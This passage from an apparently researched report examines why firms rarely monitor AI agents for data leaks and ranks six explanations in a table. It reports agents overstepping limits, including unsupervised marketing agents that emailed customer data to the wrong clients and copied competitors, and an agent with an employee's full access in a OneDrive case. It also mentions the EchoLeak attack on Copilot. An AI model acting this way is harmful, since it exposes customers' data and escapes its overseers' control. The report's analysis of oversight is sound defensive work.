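NIST's other work on agents was less advanced. The agency plans sets of security controls for single agents and groups of agents, but *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed no draft of either on 20 October. NIST's cybersecurity blog covered agent identity in Fisher (2026), *Back to the Future*, and Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and defences against those attacks, which is open for comment until 18 December.

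A firm that wants to buy a leak monitor therefore has no official benchmark for judging it. But more guidance might not change much, because firms do not always follow the advice they have. The joint guidance calls for human approval of high-impact actions, yet 70 per cent of the organisations in Zorz's article let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier.

### The argument that agents only inherit risk

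Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify firms' existing risks through the access the agents inherit. According to Convective's *AI Agents Inherit Ten Years of App Permissions. Audit First*, a team may spend two weeks deciding what a new agent should do, but an agent that runs inside an existing application can reach everything that application's accounts and keys can reach. Convective, a consultancy that helps firms modernise old software, would benefit from the audits it recommends.

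Firms have a strong case for fixing permissions first, because narrow access limits the damage from all four causes of a leak and protects the firm from its employees. Classifying data also prepares the firm to use information-flow labels.

The OneDrive case supports this view. The agent had the employee's full access, and narrower permissions or a disabled login would have limited the damage.

Another of Juncker's cases is harder to fix this way. To automate its marketing, a company gave agents its customer data, sales records and internal communications and let them act without supervision. The agents emailed customer data to the wrong clients and copied competitors on emails. The company had granted too much access, but even a carefully restricted marketing agent needs some customer data and a way to email customers. With the details of just two customers, it could send one customer's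 data to the other.

An engineer might tell an agent to send a competitor the designs she works on every day. She and the agent are both authorized to access the designs, so only a check on the recipient or the purpose could expose the leak. EchoLeak also worked within the permissions of the employee using Copilot.

Fixing permissions first is therefore sensible, but firms still need monitoring. It also does not explain why firms lack monitors, because many have not fixed their permissions either. Only a quarter of Zorz's respondents named explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI, making it the least chosen option. Nandakumara said that firms put off setting limits until they understand an agent better, "but that day rarely comes".

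### Ranking the explanations

An explanation needs evidence that the problem exists and that it keeps firms from monitoring their agents. The evidence for the first is generally much better than for the second:

| Rank | Explanation | Does the problem exist? | Does it hold back monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dependence on suppliers | Yes, as suppliers' documentation shows | Yes, where a firm cannot get the request, the data or the recipient |
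| 2 | Unclear ownership | Yes, in several surveys, some by firms with a commercial interest | Probably, but no survey compares firms with and without an owner |
| 3 | Weak incentives | Probably, given the wording of disclosure laws and the survey answers | Plausibly, but nobody has measured the effect |
| 4 | Privacy and employment law | Yes, in the law itself | It adds delay and cost, but similar monitoring of email is already common |
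| 5 | Lack of specific guidance | Yes, in the documents published by November 2026 | Doubtful, because firms ignore some of the guidance they have |
| 6 | Firms are fixing permissions first | Mostly not, in the survey Zorz describes | Little evidence |

Dependence on suppliers ranks first because a firm can check it directly, by asking each supplier for the complete record of one agent session. If the record lacks the recipient of an outgoing email, a monitor cannot check the recipient from that record, even if the firm gives the monitor an owner and a budget and takes legal advice. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are not ranked because they do not yet apply.
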